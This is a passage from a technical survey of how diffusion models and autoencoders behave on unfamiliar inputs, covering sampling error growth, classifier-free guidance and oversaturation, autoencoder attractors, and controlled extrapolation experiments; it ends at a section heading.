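Nearly all training inputs have $r$ between 0.97 and 1.03, so this state is clearly outside that range by $t = 0.7$. The shells keep shrinking as the noise falls, while the distance to the nearest training image does not. A sampler that stayed on the shells to the end could only finish at a training image.

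A noisy copy of a real, held-out photograph would give the same numbers, so being off the shells doesn't make a state unusual. However, Kaiser and Kollmann found that sampling does give the denoiser inputs unlike both the noisy images it trained on and noisy held-out images. They ran the denoiser on all three kinds of input at matched noise levels and compared its predictions using the features of an image-recognition network. The predictions from sampling states formed a separate group.

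### Extrapolation makes new images possible

Song and colleagues compared four sizes of the same model. Larger models came closer to the ideal denoiser inside the shells but departed from it more on the states visited during sampling. That departure is desirable because the ideal denoiser can only reproduce training images, and the larger models do make better images.

The next experiment kept the ideal denoiser fixed and varied the inputs on which the models learned it. A set of 100,000 images defined the ideal denoiser, and the noisy training inputs came either from those images or from a much larger set. Models trained on inputs from the 100,000 images produced new images, while models trained on inputs from the larger set only reproduced the 100,000. This held for both a transformer and a convolutional network.

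An experiment in which the true score was known suggests that extrapolation can even improve on the training target. A small network was trained on 100 points drawn from a 20-dimensional Gaussian. Inside the shells, it converged to the ideal score for those 100 points, which leads back to the points themselves. Elsewhere it came closer to the Gaussian's true score, which was not part of the training target.

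Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why networks extrapolate so usefully. Network design plays a part. Convolutional networks produced better images than transformers that fit equally well inside the shells. REPA, a training method that aligns a model's internal features with those of another image network, barely changed the model's predictions inside the shells but changed them a lot outside. Larger models also remain partly tied to their training data. Kaiser and Kollmann found that with more training and larger models, predictions along sampling runs resembled training images more, relative to held-out ones.

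A diffusion model can leave its training region without failing, but it fails when the denoiser extrapolates incorrectly there and the remaining sampling steps don't correct the error.

### From a small noise error to a large image error

Suppose the denoiser predicts the noise $e$, as in the first section, and the sampler solves for the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat{e}}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

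Here $\hat{e}$ is the predicted noise and $\hat{x}_0$ is the estimate of the clean image computed from it. This computation multiplies any error in $\hat{e}$ by $\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$. Near the start of sampling, $\sqrt{a_t}$ may be 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the noise becomes an error of about 1 in the image. If pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), that is half the range. The same noise error becomes an image error of 0.1 when $\sqrt{a_t}$ is 0.1, and only 0.005 when $\sqrt{a_t}$ is 0.9.

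How much of this error gets into the sample depends on the size of the next step. A common sampler called DDIM adds no fresh noise and mixes the two estimates at the next noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat{e}$$

If the step takes $\sqrt{a}$ from 0.01 to 0.011, the image error contributes −0.011 and the noise error contributes +0.010, so the state is off by only 0.001. If one step takes $\sqrt{a}$ from 0.01 to 0.5, the state is off by 0.49. With small steps, later network calls can correct the estimate, but they may not. A network that made the same error at every step, and whose predictions did not change in response to the drift, would still end up off by about 1.

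The size of the error in the clean estimate also depends on what the network predicts. A flow-matching network predicts the velocity $v = e - x_0$, and the clean estimate is $x_t - tv$. Since $t$ is at most 1, an error of 0.01 in the velocity causes an error of at most 0.01 in the clean estimate.

A network that predicts the clean image directly has trouble at the opposite end, when noise is low. Suppose the noise multiplier has fallen to 0.001 and the network's clean image is off by 0.01. The noise is then much smaller than the network's error, so the direction in which the network moves the image is mostly error. Pavlova and Wei (2025) found a similar effect in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*. They trained two networks to predict clean images, each on a separate set of 100,000 photographs of faces. At high noise, the two networks moved images in nearly the same direction. At a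 noise level of 0.001, the cosine similarity between their directions was 0.55, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the noise added to a face was below about 0.05, denoising left the face further from the original than the noise had.

### Errors that later steps remove, and errors they enlarge

If the state is off by a small amount $\delta$ and the denoiser makes no further errors, the error at later DDIM steps depends on how the noise estimate responds to $\delta$.

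If the noise estimate rises by $\delta/\sqrt{1-a_t}$ in response to an offset $\delta$ in the state, it accounts for the whole offset. The clean estimate stays the same, and the offset shrinks with the remaining noise until it disappears. If the noise estimate doesn't change, the clean estimate shifts by $\delta/\sqrt{a_t}$, and this shift remains in the finished image. For example, at $\sqrt{a_t} = 0.5$, an offset of 0.1 in the state becomes a shift of 0.2.

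A good denoiser removes some offsets and keeps others, depending on their direction. It removes random speckle on a picture of a 3, which looks like noise, but keeps an offset that makes the 3 lean a little to the left, which looks like a property of the image.

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample*, give a general theory of how errors move samples. They treat sampling as a dynamical system and find the directions in which small errors grow most by the end. If those directions run along the surface on which the data lie, errors move samples along it rather than away from it. They prove that this happens under certain conditions, including a strong pull toward the data near the end of sampling. On handwritten digits, moving a finished digit along the most sensitive direction produced another recognisable digit, while moving it along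 the 100th most sensitive direction produced artefacts. Only about the first 20 directions ran along the data surface.

They also added errors to the score of a CIFAR-10 model at every step, and the images looked no different. This test is mild near the end of sampling, because an accurate score has entries of about $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.01, the entries are about 100, so a fixed error of 0.1 is negligible. On a two-dimensional dataset of two crescents, added errors harmed flow-matching models more than diffusion models. Randomness in the sampler doesn't explain the difference, because the diffusion models were just as robust without it.

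The theory covers tiny errors in a model that is otherwise accurate. Even where it applies, an error that moves a sample along the data manifold can make the sample wrong. For example, a reconstruction of a patient's scan is wrong if it shows someone else's anatomy, however plausible.

Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They studied errors from methods that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its weights with fewer digits. One DDIM step turns an offset $\delta_t$ into approximately

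$$\delta_{t-1} = (A_t + B_t J_t)\,\delta_t + B_t \times (\text{new error in } \hat{e})$$

where $A_t = \sqrt{a_{t-1}/a_t}$, $B_t = \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}} - A_t\sqrt{1-a_t}$, and $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser. On a CIFAR-10 model, the largest factor by which the matrix $A_t + B_t J_t$ can stretch an offset was above 1 at every step, and they concluded that errors tend to grow exponentially. But this measures the worst direction at each step, and an offset that looks like a property of the image should grow in any working model. Whether the growth compounds depends on whether the worst directions line up from step to step.

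Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, measured how strongly three ImageNet denoisers respond to small changes in their input. The three removed noise almost equally well, but the better a model's images were, the larger its strongest responses. Training a model to respond more strongly along its main directions improved image quality, and so did training it to respond less along random directions.

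*Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) reports a measurement by Li and van der Schaar, who compared the sampler's states with properly noised data over a whole sampling run of 1,000 steps. The mismatch stayed steady in the early steps and grew rapidly near the end. Part of the growth may come from noise hiding differences early on, since any two sets of images look alike under enough noise.

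Correction also requires a denoiser that still behaves sensibly at the faulty state. Suppose every training image has the value 0 at some pixel. The ideal noise estimate there is $x/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, which removes any offset. Suppose the network instead computes $3\tanh\left(x/(3\sqrt{1-a_t})\right)$, which is almost the same for ordinary inputs because Gaussian noise rarely exceeds 3. If an earlier error has pushed the pixel to 10 when $\sqrt{a_t} = 0.5$, the ideal noise estimate is 11.5, but the network returns 3, and the clean estimate is (10 − 0.87 × 3)/0.5, or about 15. Because the denoiser saturates in the same way at every later step, the sample diverges, and the finished pixel has a value of about 15 on a scale that ends at 1.

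### What fresh noise does to earlier errors

Adding fresh noise at each sampling step can also remove earlier errors. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, generated faces in 250 steps and varied the starting noise and the injected noise separately. With the same injected noise, two runs from completely different starting noise ended with nearly the same face, at an average cosine similarity of 0.89. With different injected noise, the similarity was 0.02. After about 20 steps, the sample depended very little on its starting noise.

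They then replaced the injected noise in one fifth of the run at a time. Replacing it in the first or last fifth had much less effect than replacing it in the middle three, when the sampler determines which face it generates. Later noise largely overwrites an early change, and the image is mostly determined before a late one.

This experiment measures sensitivity to random noise, which points in a new direction each time and partly cancels. A model's errors may not cancel in this way, because a faulty denoiser may err in the same direction at every step. The early robustness also depends on the model. Changing the first fifth of the noise mattered more when the researchers repeated the test with networks trained on only 500 pictures of butterflies.

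Another way to help a sampler recover is to train the denoiser on states that the sampler itself produces, which a later section covers.

### Guidance as deliberate extrapolation

So far the sampler has left the training data by accident. Classifier-free guidance pushes it out on purpose, to make the output follow the prompt more closely. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. During training, the network sometimes receives no prompt, so it learns to predict noise both with and without one. At each sampling step, the sampler makes both predictions and combines them:

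$$\hat{e}_{\text{guided}} = \hat{e}_{\text{without}} + w\,(\hat{e}_{\text{with}} - \hat{e}_{\text{without}})$$

When the guidance weight $w$, also called the guidance scale, is 0, the prompt has no effect. At $w = 1$ the model uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt. For larger $w$, the formula extrapolates along the straight line from the prediction without the prompt through the prediction with it. The same formula works for velocities, as *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) sets out, and for clean estimates. Similar arithmetic combines scores learned for different conditions.

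Guidance multiplies the difference between the scores computed with and without the prompt. Inside the shells, the ideal denoiser returns the same training image either way, and Song and colleagues confirmed that the two ideal scores barely differ on training inputs at most noise levels. During sampling, however, they found that the two learned scores differ substantially. Guidance therefore works by enlarging the difference between two extrapolations.

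The guided estimate easily leaves the range of real images. Suppose the clean estimate for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At $w = 7.5$, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, on a scale where white is 1. An ideal denoiser never returns such a value for any dataset, because it averages pixel values between −1 and 1. The next state contains part of this 2.45, so the denoiser receives an input unlike any noisy photograph.

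Guidance can also make previously harmless errors in the learned score harmful. Suppose the data form a round cloud and the score error pushes points slightly around its centre. The cloud rotates, but the samples still have the right distribution. Guidance moves the cloud to one side, where the same error pushes it off course. Luo, Yao and Li (2026) analysed this effect in general in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*. For one class of Gaussian mixtures, they proved that errors of this kind eventually account for most of the damage from an imperfect score as the guidance weight grows. They also propose filtering out the rotational part of the error, though their evidence on real images is a visual comparison on CIFAR-10.

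Luo and colleagues cite a starker one-dimensional example by Chidambaram and colleagues. In it, strong enough guidance sends most samples outside the range of the data, even when the conditional and unconditional scores are each arbitrarily accurate on their own noisy data.

### Why strong guidance oversaturates colours

At large weights, images take on garish colours and harsh contrast. Scaling up the pixel values has this effect. If the values are measured from mid-grey, which is 0, multiplying them all by 1.5 turns a pixel with red 0.6, green 0.2 and blue −0.2 into one with 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3. The image has the same content, but every colour is further from grey.

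Much of a guidance update only makes the current clean estimate longer or shorter. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) measured this for autoguidance, a variant that extrapolates from a weaker model to a stronger one. It split the update into a part parallel to the clean estimate, which changes only the estimate's length, and a perpendicular part. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the update's length. Colours became oversaturated above a guidance weight of about 2, and removing the parallel part raised that limit to between 2.5 and 3.

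The steps themselves can also overshoot. Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, studied a property that never varies within the prompted class but does vary across all images. Measure it as a distance from the class's value. Let $\rho$ be the noise level after a step divided by the noise level before it. Late in sampling, the exact guided path multiplies the distance by $\rho^w$, while a DDIM step multiplies it by $1 - w(1-\rho)$. Here are the two factors at $w = 7.5$:

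| $\rho$ | Exact path | DDIM step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | −2.75 |

When the factor is negative, the step overshoots the class's value. At $\rho = 0.5$ it lands almost three times as far from that value as it started. Zhang calculates that avoiding overshoot at this weight takes about 74 steps if each step shrinks the noise by the same factor. With fewer steps, the sampler causes part of the oversaturation, and finer steps would remove that part. Some oversaturation would remain, because guidance can shift a class's average even with exact scores and exact steps.

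### Clipping, thresholding and newer remedies

The simplest remedy is static clipping, in which the sampler sets any value in the clean estimate above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1 at every step. This also limits the amplified noise errors from early in sampling. In the tanh example, clipping keeps the pixel from diverging to 15, but the pixel still ends near 1 when the right value is 0.

Clipping also distorts colours. Suppose guidance gives a pixel red, green and blue values of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.3, a strong orange. Clipping them at 1 gives 1, 1 and 0.3, a pale yellow. If many neighbouring pixels exceed 1, they all become 1 and the area loses its detail.

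Saharia and colleagues introduced dynamic thresholding in 2022 with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. At each step, the sampler finds a high percentile of the absolute pixel values in its estimate of the clean image. If this threshold is above 1, the sampler clips the estimate to plus or minus the threshold and then divides every value by it. With a threshold of 2.4, the orange pixel becomes 1, 0.5 and 0.125, which is paler but still orange. However, a few extreme values can reduce the contrast of the whole image.

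Both methods need a known range of valid values, but many newer models generate a compressed latent image that a decoder turns into pixels, and latent values have no natural limits. Newer remedies mostly change the guidance update instead. Adaptive Projected Guidance shrinks the parallel part of the update. Other methods vary the guidance weight during sampling or apply guidance only within a band of noise levels. CFG++ modifies the sampling step to keep the state closer to the data.

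Zhang's remedy changes one coefficient so that a step follows the exact path for the property described above. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a guidance weight of 9 and 8 steps, ordinary guidance left 38% of the pixel values in a typical image of one class outside the valid range, and the new coefficient left none. FID and KID are standard measures of how closely a set of generated images matches real ones. FID improved from 27.9 to 20.9, but KID worsened from 0.011 to 0.018. Turning guidance off wherever the steps were too coarse also removed the out-of-range values, but a classifier then recognised the requested class in 89% of images instead of 95%.

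*When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight still saturates colours in recent video models. Common evaluations can hide this problem. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that scores on all but two of the text-to-image metrics it examined rose as the weight increased from 5.5 to 20, even when the images were oversaturated. A new guidance method can therefore appear better only because it acts like a larger weight.

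## Controlled experiments on autoencoders

An autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, so researchers can feed the output back in many times. This repetition exposes tendencies that are hard to see in a single pass, and much of the experimental work on unfamiliar inputs relies on it.

### Fixed points and attractors

Let $f$ be the autoencoder, encoder followed by decoder. A fixed point is an input $x$ that the autoencoder returns unchanged, so $f(x) = x$. An attractor is a fixed point that all close enough inputs approach when $f$ is applied repeatedly. Its basin of attraction is the set of all inputs that approach it in this way.

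Take a toy autoencoder for single numbers, trained on the two examples −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = 1.5x - 0.5x^3$$

The function reproduces both examples, −1 and 1, exactly. Starting from 0.1 and feeding each output back in gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 1.00. Starting from 2 gives −1 in one pass, although 1 is the nearer example. Starting from 3 gives −9, then 351, and the values diverge.

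The slope of $f$ is 0 at both examples, so a small offset from either one shrinks. Zero is also a fixed point, but the slope there is 1.5, so nearby starting points move away from it. With many dimensions, the Jacobian replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales vectors that it keeps on the same line. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) use the standard criterion from dynamical systems theory that a fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has absolute value below 1, and is not an attractor if any has absolute value above 1.

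The largest eigenvalue also sets the speed of the return. At 0.21, an offset shrinks a millionfold in about 9 passes, while at 0.99 it takes almost 1,400. The criterion doesn't give the size of the basin. The toy autoencoder diverges when started from 3, even though both examples satisfy it easily.

### Networks that return their training examples

Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on very small datasets, then gave them inputs from outside the training data and repeatedly fed each output back in as the next input. They trained one network, with 10 layers of 512 units, on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. After 1,111 passes, most of 1,000 evenly spaced starting points had arrived at a training point. They trained another, with 7 layers of 128 units, on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection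 of handwritten digits. Under repeated passes, test digits and other images converged almost exclusively to the training digits. When they trained a 14-layer network on only 20 digits, a single pass turned arbitrary images into one of the 20.

These are wrong reconstructions that look perfect, since each output is a real, sharp digit.

The 2020 paper scaled this up to 500 small ImageNet photographs and a network of 10 layers with 1,024 units each. All 500 photographs met the eigenvalue criterion. The researchers started from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and every run ended at one of the 500. But some smaller networks, trained on 100 photographs, also had spurious attractors, which are stable outputs that match no training example. When the researchers corrupted training photographs, the large network usually restored the original but sometimes returned a different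 photograph that looked similar.

The number of examples that become attractors depends heavily on the size of the network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the same 100 MNIST digits and counted how many of them repeated passes could recover:

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
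| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

The optimiser also affects how many training images become attractors. When an 11-layer ReLU network was trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, 28 became attractors with plain gradient descent, 38 with Adam and 97 with RMSprop. All three optimisers fitted the training images almost exactly, so a low training error does not determine how the network behaves on other inputs.

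This behavior may not show after a single pass. A network trained on 2,000 digits reconstructed 58,000 test digits with an average error of only 0.0135 after one pass, and the reconstructions looked right. Repeated passes still turned the test digits into training digits. The 2019 paper proves that for any training set and any desired accuracy, some network reconstructs new data that accurately and still has every training example as an attractor.

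Most applications run an autoencoder only once, so applying it repeatedly is an artificial test, though it is closer to normal use for models that run in a rollout. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and the last frame into the first. When started from random noise, the network reproduced the whole sequence. A forecaster that did this would end up replaying its training data, and each day of the forecast would look realistic.

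It is unclear how far these results apply to working systems. The networks were trained on between 10 and 2,000 images, with far more weights than the task required, and most were trained until the squared error fell below $10^{-8}$. Practical autoencoders usually train on far more images and stop much sooner. But stopping early doesn't always prevent a network from returning its training examples, since one convolutional network in the 2019 experiments did so from early in training.

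### Why training produces attractors

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for many activation functions, infinitely many settings of an autoencoder's weights reproduce a training example perfectly without making it an attractor. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find settings that make the examples attractors, and the researchers worked out why when there is only one training example.

Let $x$ be that example, with length 1, and let the network have one hidden layer with activation $\phi$. Assume that all units start out equal, with weights proportional to $x$, and that the training steps are infinitely small. Training preserves this symmetry. The trained network then looks only at how much of $x$ the input $z$ contains, which is the number $s = x \cdot z$, and returns

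$$f(z) = \frac{\phi(vs)}{\phi(v)}\,x$$

where $v$ is a weight that training sets. At $z = x$ we have $s = 1$, so the output is exactly $x$. The largest eigenvalue there is the derivative of the fraction with respect to $s$, namely $v\phi'(v)/\phi(v)$.

With two sigmoid units whose weights all start at 1, training ends with $v = 0.929$ and an eigenvalue of 0.263. The network's output is always a scaled copy of the training image. A blank input gives the image at 70% of its brightness, and repeatedly feeding the output back in gives 92%, 98% and 99%. Because the units saturate, no input, however large, can produce more than 1.39 times the training image.

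The mathematics is harder with several training examples. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, studied extremely wide sigmoid networks and found that the magnitude of the training inputs can determine whether attractors form. With small inputs, the Jacobian can have an eigenvalue of 1 at the training examples, and the examples do not become attractors. Larger inputs reach the flat parts of the sigmoid, which brings the largest eigenvalue below 1 and makes the examples attractors.

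### Outputs that stay in the span of the data

In the network trained on one example, every output is a multiple of that example. With more training examples, under certain assumptions, every output lies in their linear span, the set of all their weighted sums.

The simplest case is an autoencoder that consists of one matrix $A$ and no activation. If gradient descent starts from $A = 0$ with a small step size $\gamma$, then after $t$ steps

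$$A = I - (I - \gamma S)^t, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^T$$

Along a direction in which no training example has a component, $S$ is zero, so $A$ stays zero. Along directions in the span of the training examples, the power shrinks to zero and $A$ approaches the identity. The trained autoencoder therefore keeps the part of the input that lies in the span and discards the rest. If the only training example is (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48).

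Radhakrishnan and colleagues extend this to a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They assume that the starting weights are combinations of the training examples. Each training step adds more combinations of those examples, so the output weights, and therefore the outputs, stay in the span of the examples. In a related result, the 2019 paper shows that the outputs of a single layer followed by an activation such as the sigmoid lie in a "nonlinear span", formed by undoing the activation on the examples, taking the linear span, and applying the activation again. That proof requires weights that start at zero, fewer examples than values per example, an adaptive step size and some restrictions on the pixel values.

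Ordinary networks start from random weights, which breaks the assumption. In the one-matrix case, training doesn't change how $A$ acts on the unfamiliar part of an input, so the random starting weights turn that part into noise, which is faint if the weights are small. Convolutional networks also need depth, because a layer of 3 × 3 filters moves information by only one pixel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a convolutional autoencoder with such filters and no activations needs at least 27 layers to project 28 × 28 images onto a training example. Layers that shrink the image reduce this number.

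The guarantee also does not prevent divergence, because a span is unbounded and the one-matrix autoencoder doubles its output whenever the input doubles. It excludes nothing when the span is the entire space, as it is for the ring of 360 points in the first section. The result is informative for 100 MNIST digits of 784 pixels each, but less so for the full 60,000 digits, which far outnumber the pixels.

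The one-matrix autoencoder maps every point in the span to itself, including the average of two training images, so a point can stay in the span without returning to a training example. The eigenvalues in those directions are exactly 1, and the autoencoder has no attractors unless the span is a single point.

### Latent codes as a flow

Those experiments followed the image from pass to pass. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, follow the latent code instead. Decoding a code $z$ and encoding the result gives a new code $E(D(z))$, and the difference between the two is an arrow attached to $z$. Together the arrows define a flow,

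$$\frac{dz}{dt} = E(D(z)) - z$$

and repeated passes move a code along it in jumps.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the arrows point towards codes that are more common in the training data, much as a score does. One condition is that the map brings any two codes closer together throughout a region that contains all its fixed points. Such a map has only one fixed point, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover networks with many attractors, the kind mostly found in the experiments.

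The experiments changed the earlier account of attractors by finding some that are not training examples. The team trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three image datasets, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. With codes of up to 16 numbers, the decoded attractors closely resembled individual training images, and the networks reconstructed test images poorly. With longer codes, the resemblance faded and the test error fell. The short codes limited the networks' capacity, so these networks returned near-copies for nearly the opposite reason to the networks of 2019 and 2020, which had more capacity than they needed.

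Attractors also changed during training. An MNIST autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code at first sent every starting input to the same attractor. Later it had many attractors, and those reached from random noise became increasingly similar to those reached from real digits. The end point alone therefore became a weaker indicator of how unusual the starting input was. The paths to the attractors still differed, and a later section covers attempts to use these paths to detect unusual inputs.

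The team also tested the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. This autoencoder is far larger than the networks in the other experiments. They ran repeated passes from 4,096 random codes and used the end points, or attractors, as building blocks to approximate images from six collections, including satellite photographs and tissue slides. The attractors gave lower errors than the same number of random directions. Random directions are a weak comparison, but the result suggests that the attractors of a large autoencoder reflect general features of images. A stable output may therefore be a typical pattern and not a copy of any training image.

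### Random pixels that come out as characters

Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, tested what ordinary autoencoders do in one pass with inputs that aren't pictures of anything. They trained 19 autoencoders on MNIST, identical except for the length of the code, and repeated this with a second set of random starting weights. They tested them on ten sets of 70,000 images of random pixels. Some sets had only black and white pixels and others had shades of grey, and the average brightness ranged from 0.13, the same as MNIST, to about 0.87.

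With very short codes, the networks turned the noise into what looked like ordinary digits, though not consistently the same ones. With somewhat longer codes, a given network turned all ten kinds of noise into much the same digit-like shape. With the longest codes, the shape was still similar across the ten kinds of noise, but it was an invented character made of pen-like strokes rather than a digit. Changing the code length or the random start gave a different character.

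The similarity across the ten sets probably arises because each unit in the first layer adds up 784 weighted pixels, and independent random variations largely cancel in such a sum. The later layers may receive much the same input from all 70,000 images in a set as they would from one flat grey square. The test therefore covers fewer kinds of unfamiliar input than one might expect from 700,000 images, and real unfamiliar inputs, such as a letter or a badly scanned digit, are less uniform.

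The pictures suggest that the networks pull anything unfamiliar back to the surface the digits lie on. To check this, Agarwala and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder. For real digits the eigenvalues averaged close to 1, so the autoencoder roughly preserved the size of small changes to a digit. For noise, the averages varied much more from one code length to another, and the eigenvalues for a single image were more spread out.

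The signs of the eigenvalues were more informative. If the product of the nonzero eigenvalues is negative, the network turns a small neighbourhood of the input into its mirror image. This almost never happened around real digits, but it happened about half the time around most kinds of noise when the codes were long enough. A network that moved each image to the nearest point on the digit surface would not cause this mirroring.

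The eigenvalues also separated the noise sets by brightness into three groups, with the largest values for the darkest images, while the pictures fell into two groups at most. Geometry may explain part of this. If a map moves every point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1, a sideways step of 0.01 becomes a step of 0.02 for a point at distance 0.5 from the centre, but only 0.002 for a point at distance 5. Brighter images are longer vectors, so their eigenvalues should be smaller.

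Agarwala and colleagues concluded that the codes for noise lie far from the codes for digits, even where the outputs look like digits. They inferred this from differences in the Jacobian's eigenvalues, assuming that the Jacobian changes smoothly with the code. In a ReLU network, however, the Jacobian can change abruptly where a unit switches on or off, so two nearby codes can have quite different eigenvalues. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

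### A surrogate for elastic structures

Engineers face this problem when they replace a slow calculation with a fast network, called a surrogate, and then use it for cases its training data didn't cover. Giacomini and Huerta (2025), in *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, tested this on the design of a plate fixed at one end with a load on its edge. The task is to fill about 40% of the available area with material so that the plate bends as little as possible.

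A conventional optimiser produced 2,700 good designs, one for each combination of 45 load positions and 60 load angles. Each design is a grid of 12,800 densities between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The surrogate turns the load position and angle into a code of up to 25 numbers, and a decoder turns the code into a design. The comparison model is an ordinary autoencoder, which receives the correct design and only has to compress and rebuild it.

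They first held out a random tenth of the designs for testing, then made twelve harder tests by removing whole blocks of positions, angles or both from the training data. The table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the correct design. The figures for the random test are averages over five splits.

| Cases missing from training | Surrogate | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
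| Random tenth | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Block of positions, well surrounded by training cases | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Block of positions at one end of the lower edge | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Block of angles, worst case for the surrogate | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Block of positions and angles, worst case | 60.0% | 25.8% |
| Average of the twelve harder tests | 29.4% | 21.1% |

A uniform grey plate with the right amount of material would score about 60% against a design made only of solid and empty cells, and the surrogate did no better than that in its worst test. Leaving out blocks surrounded by training cases barely raised the error, so distance from the training cases mattered more than whether a block was missing.

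Comparing the surrogate with the autoencoder helps locate the failure. For the block of angles, the autoencoder rebuilt unseen designs with an error of 10%, so a code of this length can represent them. The surrogate's error was nearly three times as large, which suggests that it mostly failed to find the right code for an unfamiliar angle. For the positions at the end of the lower edge, the autoencoder did badly even when given the correct design, so the decoder probably could not produce the required shapes. The two networks were trained separately, so this comparison is only a rough diagnosis.

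The surrogate's final layer is a sigmoid, which keeps every density between 0 and 1. Its errors therefore can't diverge, and it returns something plate-like for any load. Giacomini and Huerta used five of its designs from the harder tests as starting points for an optimiser that solves the equations of elasticity. Before optimisation, one design bent more than three times as much as the conventional one. Afterwards, the differences from the conventional designs averaged less than 4%, and the optimiser needed 53% fewer steps than without the surrogate.

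Two of the five uncorrected designs also exceeded the 40% area target. The correction fixed one, but the other still filled 41.4% of the area. It bent slightly less than the conventional design, probably because it contained more material.

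## Controlled experiments on diffusion models

The plate experiment was informative because Giacomini and Huerta knew exactly which loads they had left out of the training data. Nobody knows exactly what is missing from the training data of an image generator that learned from billions of internet photographs. To measure how far diffusion models extrapolate, researchers therefore train small models from scratch on images the researchers generate themselves.

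### Circles and arrows

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, built the Visual Generative Lab, a set of controlled tests. Each training image has 64 × 64 pixels and shows simple objects that differ mainly in one property: the size of a circle, its position, the angle of an arrow, or the number of circles. The model receives the value of that property as its condition. After training, the researchers request values outside the training range, and a program measures the images the model generates.

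Their standard model is a transformer with about 22 million weights that predicts the noise. They trained it on 10,000 images for each property. A circle has the right size if it overlaps the correct circle by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius. The tolerance is 2 pixels for position and 5° for angles, and the count has to be exact.

| Property | Values in training | Values tested outside | Accuracy outside | Score for always returning the nearest training value |
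|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4, 21 to 30 | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically | at least 4 pixels beyond that | 29.7% | 0% |
| Angle | 45° to 315° | the remaining 90° | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8, 9 | 52.5% | 0% |

These results are averages over three training runs, or ten for angles. For every property, accuracy was 100% on the training values and at least 96.8% on values between them (counts have no values in between), so the errors come from values outside the training range.

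In the size experiments, every run succeeded at radii from 3 to 24 pixels and failed at 1 and at 27 or more. The model thus extrapolates about 4 pixels above its training range and 2 below. These limits shift with the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32.

Beyond the limits, large circles became squarish. Circles requested near the edge of the image appeared too close to the centre, sometimes with a stray fragment beside them. One model drew between one and three circles when asked for none.

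The percentages for different properties aren't directly comparable, because the size test goes beyond the training range by up to two thirds of the range's width, while the angle test goes only one sixth of the width beyond. Up to one sixth of the width beyond the range, accuracy was 100% for size, 68.0% for angles and 29.7% for position.

### Does the condition saturate?

If the condition had saturated, the model would return a circle of radius 20 for every larger request. The last column of the table gives the score of such a model. It would pass at radius 21, where the overlap is (20/21)² ≈ 91%, but fail from 22 up, where the overlap is at most 83%. It would therefore succeed on one of the 14 radii tested, or 7.1%. A model that saturated in the same way on angles would pass on 10 of the 89 angles, those within 5° of the training range.

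The standard model did better than this rule on all four properties. At every radius outside the range except 1, its circles were closer to the right size than the rule's, even when they failed the test. So its output still responds to the condition beyond the range, but not accurately enough.

Other models did saturate. Sethi and colleagues trained some on position and angle together, using only four angles spaced 90° apart. When the researchers requested an angle between two of these, the models drew nearly every arrow at the nearest training angle, and none of the arrows passed.

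### The same training, three different outcomes

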